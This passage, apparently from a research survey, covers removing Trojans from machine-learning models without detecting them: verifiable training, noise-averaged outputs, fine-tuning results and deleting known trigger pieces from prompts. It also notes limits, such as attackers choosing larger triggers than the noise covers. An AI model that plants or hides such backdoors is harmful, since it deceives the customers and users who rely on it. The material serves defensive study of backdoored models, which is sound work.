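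### Defence without detection

A customer who cannot detect a Trojan may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss two ways to do this.

One option is to make the supplier prove that it trained the model correctly. The proof has to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the algorithm. The customer could supply those numbers, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server was honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer and supplier must also agree on a training method, so this option doesn't suit a customer who is paying for the supplier's expertise in choosing one.

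The other way is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's outputs:

g(x) = average of f(x + noise)

Suppose a slight change to a stranger's photograph raises the lock's match score from 0.1 to 0.9, but the change works in only 1 noisy copy out of 100. The average score will be 0.108, so the door will stay shut. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two inputs much closer together than the size of the noise receive nearly the same averaged score, however the attacker designed the model. The averaged scores also remain accurate if the correct answer does not change sharply between similar inputs.

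The customer has to know roughly how large the attacker's change could be. Noise strong enough to hide a yellow square might also hide the faces, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory of removing Trojans without detecting them. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on such removal because of their own results on detection.

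Fine-tuning is easier to try but has no such guarantee. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the altered layers on a small set of clean images for 20 passes. The attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, but stayed above 99% for two other networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images recovered quickly even where the Trojan remained, so it did not reliably show whether the repair had worked.

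Removing a Trojan is much simpler when the customer knows the trigger. In six of Khilar's models, deleting one recovered piece of the trigger from every prompt lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, without changing the weights.

Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI that completely removing a Trojan without harming normal performance is still unsolved, and that a defender cannot be sure a repaired model is clean. The noise-averaging proof is consistent with this because it covers only triggers below a known size and leaves the Trojan in the model. After fine-tuning, a customer without the trigger cannot tell whether the attack success rate has fallen to 3% or is still 99%.
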